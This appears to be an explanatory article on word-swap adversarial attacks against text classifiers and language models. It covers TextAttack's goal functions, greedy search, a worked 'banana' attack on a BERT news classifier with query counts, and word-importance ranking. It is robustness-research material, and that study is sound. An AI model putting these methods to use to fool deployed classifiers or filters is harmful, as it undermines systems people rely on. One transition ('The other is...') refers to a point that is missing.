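# Word-swap attacks on language models: greedy search, generic replacement words, rare words and perplexity

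## Text classifiers, language models and the idea of a word swap

A word swap replaces one word of a text with another and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers use word swaps to find out how much the output of a language-processing model depends on individual words, by comparing its outputs for the original and altered texts. When they choose the swaps to change the output, the procedure is called a word-swap attack, and the model under test is the victim model. The relevant models here are text classifiers, which assign a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, and language models, which estimate how probable each possible next piece of a text is.

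### From words to probabilities

Both kinds of model work on tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and the model looks up a vector of numbers for each one. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words tend to be split into several. *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?* (Dudy and Bedrick, 2020) gives the example of "velociraptor", which takes several tokens because it is long and infrequent. An attacker who swaps one word can therefore replace a single token with three or four.

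BERT, a network from Google, is the usual basis for the classifiers in this literature. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, gave it a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and had it compute a vector for every token from the context on both sides. A special token, [CLS], stands in front of every input, and its final vector $h_{[CLS]}$ serves as a summary of the whole text. To turn BERT into a classifier with $K$ labels, a developer adds one layer that converts this vector into $K$ scores, and then trains the whole network on labelled examples. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still gives the recipe in this form:

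$$p(y \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}(W h_{[CLS]} + b), \qquad \operatorname{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the review is "The film was dull" and the scores are 1.2 for "negative" and −0.3 for "positive". The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, so the classifier's answer is "negative". With two labels, the answer changes only when the probability of the correct label drops below one half. A swap that lowers it from 0.82 to 0.55 does not change the answer, but an attacker who can read the probabilities can tell that the swap helped.

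Before BERT is trained on labels, it learns to fill gaps in text. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each training text for the network to predict. They replaced 80% of these with a special token, [MASK], replaced 10% with a random token, and left the rest unchanged. The input therefore contains [MASK] and some random tokens in this first stage of training, but [MASK] does not occur in the second stage, when BERT is trained on its task.

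GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, works from left to right. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it on about 8 million web documents with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position it gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, using only the tokens that came before. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

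$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Swapping a word in the middle of a text can thus change the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to that word and the words after it, but not to the words before it. In BERT, the same swap can change the vector of every token.

### Adversarial examples in text

An adversarial example for a text classifier is made by changing a correctly classified text in a permitted way so that the prediction changes. The original must be correctly classified, or the classifier's ordinary mistakes would count as successes for the attack. For this reason, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked only texts that their classifiers had got right.

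What counts as "permitted" is up to whoever designs the attack. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wrote their version as two conditions on the changed text $X_{adv}$, where $F$ is the classifier and $\mathrm{Sim}$ scores how alike two texts are:

$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X), \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

Other designers set no similarity condition and would allow "banana" to replace any word. The new prediction then may or may not be a mistake.

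The idea came from image recognition, but it is harder to apply to text. An attacker can shift thousands of pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Alzantot and colleagues point out that in text a reader can see every change, and replacing a single word can alter a document's meaning. Words are also discrete, so an attacker cannot move "film" 1% of the way to "movie" as they might make a pixel 1% brighter. Attacks on text can change characters ("gello" for "hello", an example from *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026)), whole words, or sentences, for instance by paraphrasing them.

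Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and look at the outputs. Each submission is called a query. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues' attack used an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words. Their attacker could see the classifier's probabilities as well as its answers. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) limits the attacker to seeing the top label, so the attacker can't tell when a swap lowers the probability of the correct label without changing the top label.

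In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which estimate how the model's error would respond to a small change in its input. The discreteness of words looks like an obstacle to this, and Alzantot and colleagues cite it as a reason to avoid gradients. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way round. They write each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. Let $J$ be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse. The estimated effect of changing character $a$ to character $b$ at a given place is then

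$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible change at every position. An attacker without gradients would have to query each change separately. The estimate is less accurate than a query, because the formula assumes that the loss changes linearly over the whole jump from the original word to its replacement. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, doubt that this assumption holds in most cases, but note that the search usually finds an adversarial example anyway.

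### The first attacks, 2016 to 2020

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) described an early gradient-guided attack on words in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They attacked a recurrent network, an older design that processes text word by word, which they had trained to classify film reviews. The reviews averaged 71 words, and changing about 9 of them made the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews they tried. The network had been trained on these same reviews, and the method did not ensure that the altered text stayed readable.

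HotFlip followed in December 2017, mainly as an attack on characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto changed the classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping whole words. They required each replacement to be close in meaning and the same part of speech, and they left very common grammatical words ("stop words") unchanged, because a swap such as "good" for "bad" ought to change a classifier's answer. Under those rules, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

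Attacks with synonyms soon did far better. Alzantot and colleagues drew candidates from a space of word vectors in which near neighbours are synonyms, and searched through combinations with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most promising variants. They changed the classifier's answer on 97% of long film reviews while altering 14.7% of the words on average. In one case they replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" and made two other small swaps, and the classifier went from calling the review negative with 78.0% confidence to calling it positive with 59.8%. A year later, TextFooler, a synonym attack by Jin and colleagues, cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% with 16.7% of the words changed, and on long ones from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6.1% changed. Ebrahimi and colleagues stopped at two swaps and required closer synonyms than Jin and colleagues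 did, so HotFlip's 2% is not evidence that the classifier it attacked was that much more robust.

Such mismatches were common. Research groups tested their attacks on different texts and different victim models, often without releasing code, so nobody could say with confidence which attack was stronger. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with a software library that builds 16 published attacks from the same four parts: a goal function, constraints, a transformation and a search method. Roth and colleagues sort the field along the same lines in their survey. They describe allowing any replacement as the simplest and most effective choice, but one that attackers usually avoid because the result is likely to be ungrammatical and to lose its meaning.

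### Negative log-likelihood and perplexity

A language model offers a way to put a number on how odd a swapped text has become. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text is minus the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token, and perplexity is the exponential of the NLL:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = e^{\mathrm{NLL}}$$

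Take "The film was dull" as four tokens, and swap "film" for "banana". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Original | Probability | −ln p | After the swap | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 2.303 | The | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| film | 0.01 | 4.605 | banana | 0.00001 | 11.513 |
| was | 0.25 | 1.386 | was | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| dull | 0.004 | 5.521 | dull | 0.0004 | 7.824 |
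| **Average (NLL)** | | **3.45** | | | **5.76** |
| **Perplexity** | | **31.6** | | | **316** |

A perplexity of 31.6 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 32 equally likely tokens. The swap multiplies perplexity by ten. Three quarters of the rise in NLL comes from "banana". The rest comes from "dull", which the attacker did not change but which is less likely to describe a banana.

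Perplexity needs a model that predicts from left to right. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* explains that it is not well defined for BERT, so a researcher who attacks a BERT classifier has to measure perplexity with another model, such as GPT-2. Perplexity also depends on the procedure. Hugging Face's documentation reports 19.44 for a large GPT-2 on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles when the model processes the text in separate blocks, and 16.44 when the blocks overlap and most tokens have more context. The tokenizer matters too, because perplexity is averaged over tokens. Dudy and Bedrick argue that two models that split text differently are doing tasks that cannot be compared numerically. The reliable measure is the change in perplexity between the original and the swapped text, under one model and one procedure.

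*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026), a study of the internal design of language models, includes a test that replaces random words of Wikipedia text with "AAA", a replacement as meaningless as "banana". The standard model, with 190 million parameters, had a perplexity of 122.8 on clean text and 191.7 when 5% of the words were replaced.

### Word frequency

How probable a word is depends partly on how common it is in general, which can be measured by its Zipf frequency, the base-10 logarithm of the number of times it occurs per billion words. *SUBTLEX-UK* (van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues, 2014) introduced this scale for research on reading. A word with a score of 3 occurs once per million words, and each additional point means the word is ten times as common.

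"The" scores above 7. The wordfreq package's PyPI page lists "cafe" at 11.7 occurrences per million words, a score of about 4.1. "Giraffes" scores just under 3, and "polychora" (a term from geometry) scores below 1 because it occurs only a few times per billion words, according to ConceptNet's *wordfreq 1.4*. Zipf frequency does not depend on context, so "giraffes" counts as rare even after "At the zoo we saw the", where a language model may give it a fairly high probability.

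### Two questions about a swap

A swap can change the model's answer, make the text less predictable, or do both. "The banana was dull" has ten times the perplexity of the original in the example above, but a classifier that relies on "dull" will still answer "negative". The swaps of "terrible" for "horrific" changed the answer with ordinary words that suit a film review. Alzantot and colleagues had used a language model to discard candidates that did not fit the surrounding words.

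Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, studied something close to both questions on GPT-2. They corrupted Wikipedia text in six ways and recorded the NLL and how much the model's continuation of the text changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing 30% of the tokens at random changed the continuation about as much as replacing 30% of the words at random (0.58 and 0.57). But the NLL, which was 3.92 on clean text, rose to 8.57 with the random tokens and only 7.38 with the random words. Raising the share of randomly changed characters from 30% to 50% changed the continuation more (from 0.88 to 0.93) but lowered the NLL from 7.21 to 6.73. These figures do not settle how often the two effects diverge in a word-swap attack, because the study measured continuations rather than a classifier's labels, and GPT-2 is small by current standards.

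## Building a greedy attack from four parts

A word-swap attack tries to change a classifier's answer, but there are usually too many combinations of swaps to test them all. If a text has 18 replaceable words, and each can either stay or become "banana", the text has $2^{18} - 1 = 262{,}143$ altered versions. A greedy search tests only a tiny fraction of these. At each step, it makes the one swap that does most to push the classifier toward a different answer, and it never undoes a swap. Morris and colleagues built such a search into their library, TextAttack. The library's tutorial on custom attacks uses it to replace words with "banana" until a news classifier gives a different label.

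### The four parts

TextAttack's documentation now lists 24 published attacks, eight more than in 2020, and each still combines the same four parts.

The goal function gives every changed text a score and decides whether the attack has succeeded. The "banana" attack uses a goal function for untargeted classification, which means that any wrong label will do. In TextAttack's code, the score of a changed text $x'$ with true class $y$ is

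$$s(x') = 1 - p(y \mid x')$$

and the attack succeeds when some class other than $y$ has the highest probability. The score matters because most swaps don't change the label by themselves. A drop in the true class's probability from 0.82 to 0.55 raises the score from 0.18 to 0.45, which gives the search something to build on. A developer can also set a threshold, such as 0.1, and the attack then succeeds only when the probability of the true class falls below it. A targeted goal function asks for one particular wrong label.

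The transformation takes a text and returns a list of changed texts. For a word swap, each changed text differs from the input in one word. A transformation that tries 15 synonyms per word returns a list about 15 times as long as one that tries only "banana".

Constraints remove candidates that the attack's designer does not want to allow. TextAttack applies some of them before it builds any candidates. A rule against changing stop words depends only on the word at each position, so TextAttack passes it to the transformation, which skips stop words. A rule about similarity in meaning needs a finished candidate, so TextAttack applies it afterwards. Some of these later rules compare the candidate with the original text, while others compare it with the current text, which already contains the earlier swaps. This can make a large difference in a long attack, because ten swaps may each change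 the meaning only slightly but together move the text far from the original.

The search method decides which candidates to test and which one to continue from.

### How the parts call one another

An attack on a single text runs as follows:

1. The goal function queries the victim model about the original text. If the model already gives the wrong label, the library skips the text.
2. The search method calls a function named `get_transformations` on the current text. This function runs the transformation, discards any result identical to the current text, and applies the remaining constraints.
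3. The search method passes the surviving candidates to a second function, `get_goal_results`, which sends them to the goal function. The goal function queries the victim model about each candidate and returns its score and status. The status records whether the attack has succeeded or is still searching.
4. The search method picks a candidate to continue from and goes back to step 2, or it stops.

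The search method uses only scores and does not interact directly with the victim model. The same search can therefore attack a classifier or a translation system, as long as the goal function can turn the system's output into a number.

Morris and colleagues also had the library store the model's output for every text it tests, so that the search can reuse the output if it returns to the same text. This made the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues five times faster. It doesn't speed up a greedy search that can change each word only once, because each candidate contains one more swap than any text tested in earlier rounds.

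### Full greedy search

Full greedy search tries every permitted swap in every round. In pseudocode:

```
current = original text
repeat:
    candidates = all texts that differ from current by one permitted swap
    if there are no candidates:
        stop: the attack has failed
    query the victim model about every candidate
    current = the candidate with the lowest probability for the true class
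    if the model's label for current is wrong:
        stop: the attack has succeeded
```

The search is called "full" to distinguish it from greedy searches that use less compute by scoring each word once at the start and then swapping words in the order set by those scores.

TextAttack's documentation describes its `GreedySearch` as beam search with a beam width of 1. Beam search keeps several of the best candidates after each round, eight by default, while a width of 1 keeps only the best. The loop in TextAttack's source code matches the pseudocode above, except that it also stops if the attack reaches the query limit, which applies only if the user sets one.

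The search always moves to the best candidate of the round, even if that candidate is worse than the current text. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.60 and every remaining swap would raise it, the best of them to 0.63. The search makes that swap and continues. It can therefore get past rounds in which no swap helps, but an attack that never succeeds ends with every permitted word replaced.

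The other is that the loop checks for success only in the candidate with the highest score. With more than two labels, this candidate may fail while another succeeds. Imagine a news item whose true class is Business and two candidates with these probabilities:

| | Business | World | Sports | Sci/tech | Score | Label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | No |
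| Candidate B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.55 | Yes |

The search keeps A and starts another round, even though it has already queried a text that changes the label. It can therefore report more swaps than necessary. This can't happen with two labels, because the label then changes exactly when the probability of the true class drops below one half. If any candidate brings that probability below one half, the candidate with the lowest probability does too.

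### The "banana" attack

The victim model in the tutorial is a BERT classifier trained on AG News, a collection of short news items labeled World, Sports, Business or Sci/tech. The library already has most of the code for the transformation, including the part that splits a text into words. The tutorial adds a single method, which takes a word and returns its list of possible replacements, always `["banana"]`.

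The tutorial describes an attack without constraints, but its code includes two. The first prevents the attack from changing the same position twice. This has no practical effect here, because replacing "banana" with "banana" leaves the text unchanged and the library discards unchanged texts anyway. The second protects stop words, so the attack changes words like "pension" but not words like "after". This rule is case-sensitive, so the attack replaced "The" and "During" at the start of sentences but never "the". No constraint requires the altered text to be grammatical or to keep its meaning.

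The attack is black-box because it uses only the classifier's output probabilities. The library would list it as white-box if either the transformation or the search method needed gradients.

### The first example

The first news item is about the pension scheme of Turner & Newall, a British company with a troubled American owner. Seven of its 25 words are protected stop words, so the attack may change the other 18. The classifier labels the original text as Business with a probability that rounds to 100%.

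In the first round, the search builds 18 texts, one for each position "banana" can take. The classifier scores them all, and the search keeps the text with the lowest probability for Business. Many of the 18 probabilities probably still round to 100%, but the search compares the unrounded numbers, so even a tiny drop can determine which text it keeps.

The second round starts from the winning text and tests the 17 remaining positions, the third tests 16, and so on. After six rounds, the opening reads "Fears for T N banana after banana banana representing banana at Turner", and the classifier labels the item World with a probability of 89%. The attack replaced "pension", "talks", "Unions", "workers", "disappointed" and "Mogul" (from the owner's name, Federal Mogul). The tutorial's log contains only the final text, so the order of the swaps is unknown.

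The log and the code together show that the search would have stopped earlier if the label had changed, so Business was still the most probable of the four classes after five swaps, with a probability of at least 25%. The sixth and last swap lowered that to at most about 11%. The text still contained several words that suggest business news after that swap, including "firm", "parent" and a second "talks".

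### What the search costs

The six rounds took $18 + 17 + 16 + 15 + 14 + 13 = 93$ queries. In general, if a text has $n$ permitted words with one replacement for each, round $j$ tests $n - j + 1$ candidates. The number of queries after $k$ swaps is

$$Q(n, k) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (n - j + 1) = kn - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

For a text with 40 permitted words that needs 8 swaps, this gives $8 \times 40 - 28 = 292$ queries. If the label never changes, the search continues until $k = n$ and takes $n(n+1)/2$ queries, or 820 for the same text. A text twice as long that needs twice as many swaps takes 1,160 queries, about four times the original 292.

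Running time depends on how the queries are batched as well as how many there are. TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* gives a default batch size of 32, so the model processes up to 32 texts at once. The 292 queries then need 16 batches, two for each round. The rounds must run one after another because the candidates in each round depend on the swap chosen in the previous one.

### Ten news items

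The tutorial runs the attack on the first ten items of the AG News test set. The classifier labelled all ten correctly before the attack, so the library skipped none. The word and swap counts in the table below come from the texts in the tutorial's log, and the query counts come from the formula.

| News item | True class | Words | Permitted ($n$) | Swaps ($k$) | Queries | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
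| Pension talks | Business | 25 | 18 | 6 | 93 | World (89%) |
| Private spaceflight | Sci/tech | 52 | 41 | 23 | 690 | World (64%) |
| Grant for peptide research | Sci/tech | 44 | 28 | 13 | 286 | Business (77%) |
| Wildfire forecasts | Sci/tech | 54 | 35 | 4 | 134 | World (65%) |
| Smog from dairy farms | Sci/tech | 33 | 26 | 4 | 98 | World (62%) |
| Copyright campaign in schools | Sci/tech | 137 | 76 | 24 | 1,548 | World (53%) |
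| Author of computer viruses | Sci/tech | 111 | 74 | 74 | 2,775 | None |
| Encryption keys | Sci/tech | 125 | 85 | 85 | 3,655 | None |
| E-mail scam | Sci/tech | 17 | 13 | 2 | 25 | World (100%) |
| Card fraud unit | Sci/tech | 32 | 26 | 1 | 26 | World (77%) |

The queries add up to 9,330. Adding one query for each original text makes 9,340, or 934 per text, which matches the average reported in the tutorial. Putting the average $n$ (42.2) and the average $k$ (23.6) into the formula would give only 729 per text, because long texts that withstand many swaps take disproportionately many queries. The two failed attacks account for 69% of all queries. A successful attack took about 364 on average, including the query for the original text.

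The attack succeeded on eight texts and failed on two, so its success rate is 80% and the classifier's accuracy under attack is 20%. These figures add up to 100% only because the classifier had labelled all ten texts correctly before the attack. The library skips texts that the classifier already gets wrong, leaving them out of the success rate but counting them as errors in the accuracy under attack.

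The tutorial also reports that the attack changed 18.71% of the words on average, in texts with an average of 63 words. The first figure covers only the eight successes, whereas the second covers all ten texts. In the two failures the search replaced every permitted word, about two thirds of each text, and including them would raise the average to 28%. The average also hides a wide spread among the successes, from 3% of the words for the card fraud item to 44% for the spaceflight item. (The tutorial's closing remark that some texts needed up to 17 swaps is a mistake, since two of them needed 23 and 24.)

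The texts that needed few swaps are more informative. In the item about an e-mail scam, the attack replaced "E-mail" and "phishing", which left a story about police and a fraud squad. World may not be a wrong label for that story. The card fraud item changed label after the attack replaced the second of two mentions of "card", although the headline still began with "Card fraud unit". One of the four swaps in the wildfire item removed "AP", the name of the news agency. This suggests that the classifier uses agency names as clues to the topic, but one swap among four is weak evidence.

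Both failures were Sci/tech texts, which would happen 80% of the time by chance because nine of the ten texts were Sci/tech. Length may explain the failures, which were the second and third longest texts, although the attack succeeded on the longest. Another possible explanation is that the classifier tends to choose Sci/tech when a text contains little but "banana" and stop words, as it did for both failed texts once the search had replaced every permitted word.

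A second, smaller run in the tutorial fits this last explanation. The attack changed the labels of all four headlines that the tutorial's author had made up, one for each class:

| Made-up headline about | Swaps | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria deaths in Africa | 1 | World (96%) | Sci/tech (80%) |
| Baseball's World Series | 3 | Sports (98%) | Sci/tech (87%) |
| Exxon Mobil's new chief executive | 4 | Business (99%) | Sci/tech (94%) |
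| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI | 1 | Sci/tech (93%) | Business (100%) |

The three headlines from other classes all became Sci/tech. The altered Exxon headline was "banana banana banana a new banana", which doesn't mention science or technology. These headlines averaged about 8 words and 12.75 queries, which again matches the formula exactly when the query for the original is included.

Ten texts can't show much about the classifier's general robustness. Even if they were a random sample, 8 successes out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, at the 95% confidence level. They were instead the first ten items of the test set, which include no Sports or World story. The tutorial also doesn't compare the greedy search with randomly chosen positions, so we can't tell how much of the 80% success rate is due to the search. It uses only one replacement word, so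 we can't tell whether "banana" works better or worse than "table" would. These limits don't matter for the tutorial's purpose, which was to teach people how to write a transformation.

### From "banana" to synonyms

Replacing one part of the attack gives a different attack. The published attack most similar to the "banana" attack is a 2018 attack by Kuleshov and colleagues. TextAttack's version of it uses the same `GreedySearch`, the same goal function and the same two rules about stop words and repeated changes. Its transformation replaces each word with one of its 15 nearest neighbours in the kind of word-vector space that Alzantot and colleagues used. It also adds three constraints: the attack may change at most half of the words, the altered text must stay similar in meaning to the original, and a language model must not assign it a much lower probability than the original.

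With $m$ candidate replacements for every word, full greedy search needs up to $m \cdot Q(n, k)$ queries. For the text with 40 permitted words and 8 swaps, that is up to $15 \times 292 = 4{,}380$ queries with 15 synonyms per word, and up to 14,600 with 50. The real numbers are lower because the constraints remove many candidates before the model receives them.

TextFooler, the synonym attack by Jin and colleagues, does use up to 50 candidates per word. TextAttack's recipe for it differs from the "banana" attack in three of the four parts:

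| Part | "Banana" attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | "banana" | The 50 nearest neighbours of each word |
| Constraints | No stop words, no repeated changes | The same, plus limits on the distance between word vectors, a matching part of speech, and similarity of the whole text |
| Search method | Full greedy search | Greedy search in a fixed order of word importance |

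The search method avoids most of the queries that 50 candidates would otherwise require, because it tests the replacements for one word at a time. The constraints are meant to keep the correct answer the same. They seem to have worked in an example from Morris and colleagues, in which TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless" in a film review and a BERT classifier changed its answer.

A higher success rate can come from a better search, a better transformation or looser constraints, so TextAttack's documentation warns against comparing its ready-made recipes. If TextFooler had a success rate of 90% on the same ten news items, synonyms might not be the reason, because its search and constraints also differ from those of the "banana" attack. To measure the effect of synonyms, a researcher would take the "banana" attack and change only the transformation. This is easy in TextAttack, where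 a user can specify all four parts in a single command. One command in the documentation attacks a classifier of Yelp reviews with full greedy search and synonyms from WordNet, an English dictionary database, and allows changes to at most 75% of the words.

### Attacking a translator

A translation system has no labels, so an attack on it needs a different goal function. TextAttack has several. One is to produce a translation that differs from the original translation at every word position. Another is to minimise the BLEU score, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. A third is to maximise the number of single-character edits that separate the new translation from the reference.

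Morris and colleagues point out that TextFooler's search, transformation and constraints can be used to attack a translation model once someone has written a goal function for translation. The library's version of Seq2Sick, a published attack on translation models, is close to this combination. It swaps words for neighbours in the same kind of vector space and uses the same type of search, and its goal is to change every word of the output. Morris and colleagues provide a command that runs it against Google's T5 model on English-to-German translation.

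The goal function defines what counts as success, but it can be a poor measure of damage. Suppose the original translation is "Der Film war langweilig" ("The film was boring") and the attacked one is "Ja, der Film war langweilig" ("Yes, the film was boring"). The extra word moves all the others by one place. If the goal is a different word in every position, the attack has succeeded, although the translation has barely changed. The BLEU score would still be fairly high because the two sentences share several consecutive words.

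### A goal function for a language model

The library has no goal function for the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text under a language model. Writing one would take little code, because TextAttack accepts any model that receives a list of texts and returns something that the goal function can process. The model's output would be the NLL of each text, and the natural score is the increase over the original:

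$$s(x') = \mathrm{NLL}(x') - \mathrm{NLL}(x)$$

Computing a candidate's NLL takes one pass through the language model, so each candidate still requires one query and the formula for $Q(n, k)$ is unchanged.

An attack on a classifier can stop when the label changes, but an attack that raises the NLL has no such end point, because the NLL can always be a little higher. One solution is to set a threshold. A goal function that required $s(x') \geq \ln 10 \approx 2.30$ would stop the attack as soon as the perplexity was ten times that of the original. In the worked example with invented probabilities, "The banana was dull" just reaches this threshold. The other solution is to run the attack for the highest possible score, with no end point. TextAttack lets a developer declare a goal function "maximizable", and its *GoalFunctionResult class* has a separate status, "maximizing", for such attacks.

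Full greedy search needs a limit in that case. Its loop returns the best candidate of the last round, even if an earlier round had a better one. Without a limit, the search continues until no permitted words are left to swap, so the attack would always return a text full of "banana". That text may not have the highest NLL, because a language model may give "banana" a high probability after a long run of the same word. A constraint that allows at most five swaps, for example, would end the search while each swap still raised the NLL.

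The developer also has to decide which tokens to include in the average. If the swapped words are included, the search will favour positions where "banana" itself is most surprising, as that word accounted for most of the rise in "The banana was dull". Averaging over only the unchanged words would favour swaps that most disturb the model's predictions for the rest of the text.

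## Ranking words first, other searches and what a failed search proves

Full greedy search measures all the remaining words again after every swap, even those the swap hardly affected. Many published attacks, including TextFooler, use word importance ranking to avoid this repeated work.

### Word importance ranking

1. The attacker queries the victim model about the original text and notes the probability of the true class.
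2. The attacker gives every permitted word an importance score, for instance by deleting the word and noting how far that probability falls.
3. The attacker sorts the words from most to least important.
4. Starting at the top of the list, the attacker tries every permitted replacement for one word and keeps the one that lowers the probability most.
5. If the label has changed, the attack stops. Otherwise the attacker leaves the swap in place and goes on to the next word.

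The variants differ only in how they score a word. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, tested four. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of the true class, $x_{-i}$ for the text without word $i$, $x_{i \to w}$ for the text with $w$ in its place, $e_i$ for the word's vector and $J$ for the model's loss:

$$I_{\text{del}} = p(x) - p(x_{-i}), \qquad I_{\text{unk}} = p(x) - p(x_{i \to \text{[UNK]}})$$

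$$I_{\text{weighted}} = I_{\text{unk}} \cdot \max_{w}\,[\,p(x) - p(x_{i \to w})\,], \qquad I_{\text{grad}} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial J}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

[UNK] is the token that stands for any word outside the vocabulary. The weighted score multiplies the effect of hiding a word by the effect of the best replacement the attacker has for it. Suppose a classifier calls "A dull film with a terrible script" negative with a probability of 0.90, and the effects are as follows (the numbers are invented):

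| Word | Fall with [UNK] | Fall with best synonym | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| dull | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| script | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| film | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The [UNK] score puts "terrible" first, although its synonyms barely help the attacker. The weighted score puts "dull" first.

The gradient score takes only one forward and one backward pass, but it works only in a white-box attack. Because it uses the gradient's length and ignores its direction, it estimates how sensitive the model is to a word, not whether any available replacement would move the output toward the attacker's goal.

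These rankings use [UNK] only to measure each word's effect. The attacker puts it in a word's place, records the probability, and then restores the word, so the finished adversarial example contains only ordinary words. Roth and colleagues list two other substitutes that attackers have used for this purpose, [MASK] and a vector of zeros, and describe all three as tokens that in theory have no effect of their own on the prediction. In the "banana" attack, "banana" could be used both to rank words and to replace them. Ranking words this way would amount to running the first round of full greedy search and never updating its scores.

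### What ranking saves

In the earlier example, the text has $n = 40$ permitted words and requires $k = 8$ swaps, with $m$ candidate replacements per word. Ranking the words by deletion or [UNK] takes $n$ queries and each swap takes $m$, so the total is $n + mk$.

| Search | 1 candidate per word | 50 candidates per word |
|---|---|---|
| Full greedy | 292 | 14,600 |
| Ranking by deletion or [UNK] | 40 + 8 = 48 | 40 + 400 = 440 |
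| Ranking by weighted score | 80 + 8 = 88 | 2,040 + 400 = 2,440 |
| Ranking by gradient | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 + 400 = 401 |

The last row counts the forward and backward pass as one query. The comparison assumes that every search needs eight swaps. A search with a fixed order may need more, because the scores go out of date as the text changes, but it could make many more swaps and still use fewer queries than greedy search. Even if a search that ranks words by [UNK] had to swap all 40 words, it would take 80 queries with one candidate per word and 2,040 with 50.

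Ranking the words first saves the most queries when an attack fails. The "banana" attack used 6,430 queries in total on the two news items where it failed. With ranking, failing on the same two items would have taken 318.

### Words that matter only together

Both searches choose words by their individual effects, which can mislead them. Imagine that the attacker may change three words in "A superb, moving film with a clever ending", and that the classifier gives these probabilities for "positive":

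| Words swapped | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| superb | 0.90 |
| moving | 0.90 |
| clever | 0.80 |
| superb, clever | 0.78 |
| moving, clever | 0.78 |
| superb, moving | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.55 |

Either "superb" or "moving" is enough to keep the classifier confident, so swapping one achieves nothing while the other remains. Full greedy search swaps "clever" first, then one of the other two, and then the last. The probability goes from 0.80 to 0.78 to 0.55. It never drops below one half, so the attack fails, even though swapping only "superb" and "moving" would have changed the label. Ranking also fails, because it gives "superb" and "moving" an importance of zero.

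Beam search with a width of 2 would succeed because it keeps "clever" and one of the tied words after the first round, so it tests the pair in the second. In a longer text, though, many other words might have small effects and push both "superb" and "moving" out of the beam.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, asked when greedy search can be trusted. They let $f(S)$ be the highest probability of the attacker's target label that the attacker can reach by changing any or all of the words in a set $S$. Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard, even for some simple (convex) classifiers, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But greedy search comes with a guarantee if $f$ is submodular, which means that a word adds less the more words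 the attacker has already changed. For every set $A$ contained in a larger set $B$, and every word $w$ outside $B$,

$$f(A \cup \{w\}) - f(A) \;\geq\; f(B \cup \{w\}) - f(B)$$

Under this condition, greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the largest gain possible with the same number of swaps.

The film review is not submodular. Adding "moving" to the empty set does not raise the probability of "negative", but adding it to a set that already contains "superb" raises it by 0.50. With two swaps, greedy search raises the probability by 0.12, while the best pair raises it by 0.50. Submodularity would have guaranteed greedy search an increase of at least 0.32.

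Even if $f$ is submodular, greedy search may not change the label, because it is only guaranteed to achieve about 63% of the best possible gain. If the target label's probability starts at 0.10 and must reach 0.50, greedy search is guaranteed to succeed only if the best set of swaps would raise the probability to at least about 0.73.

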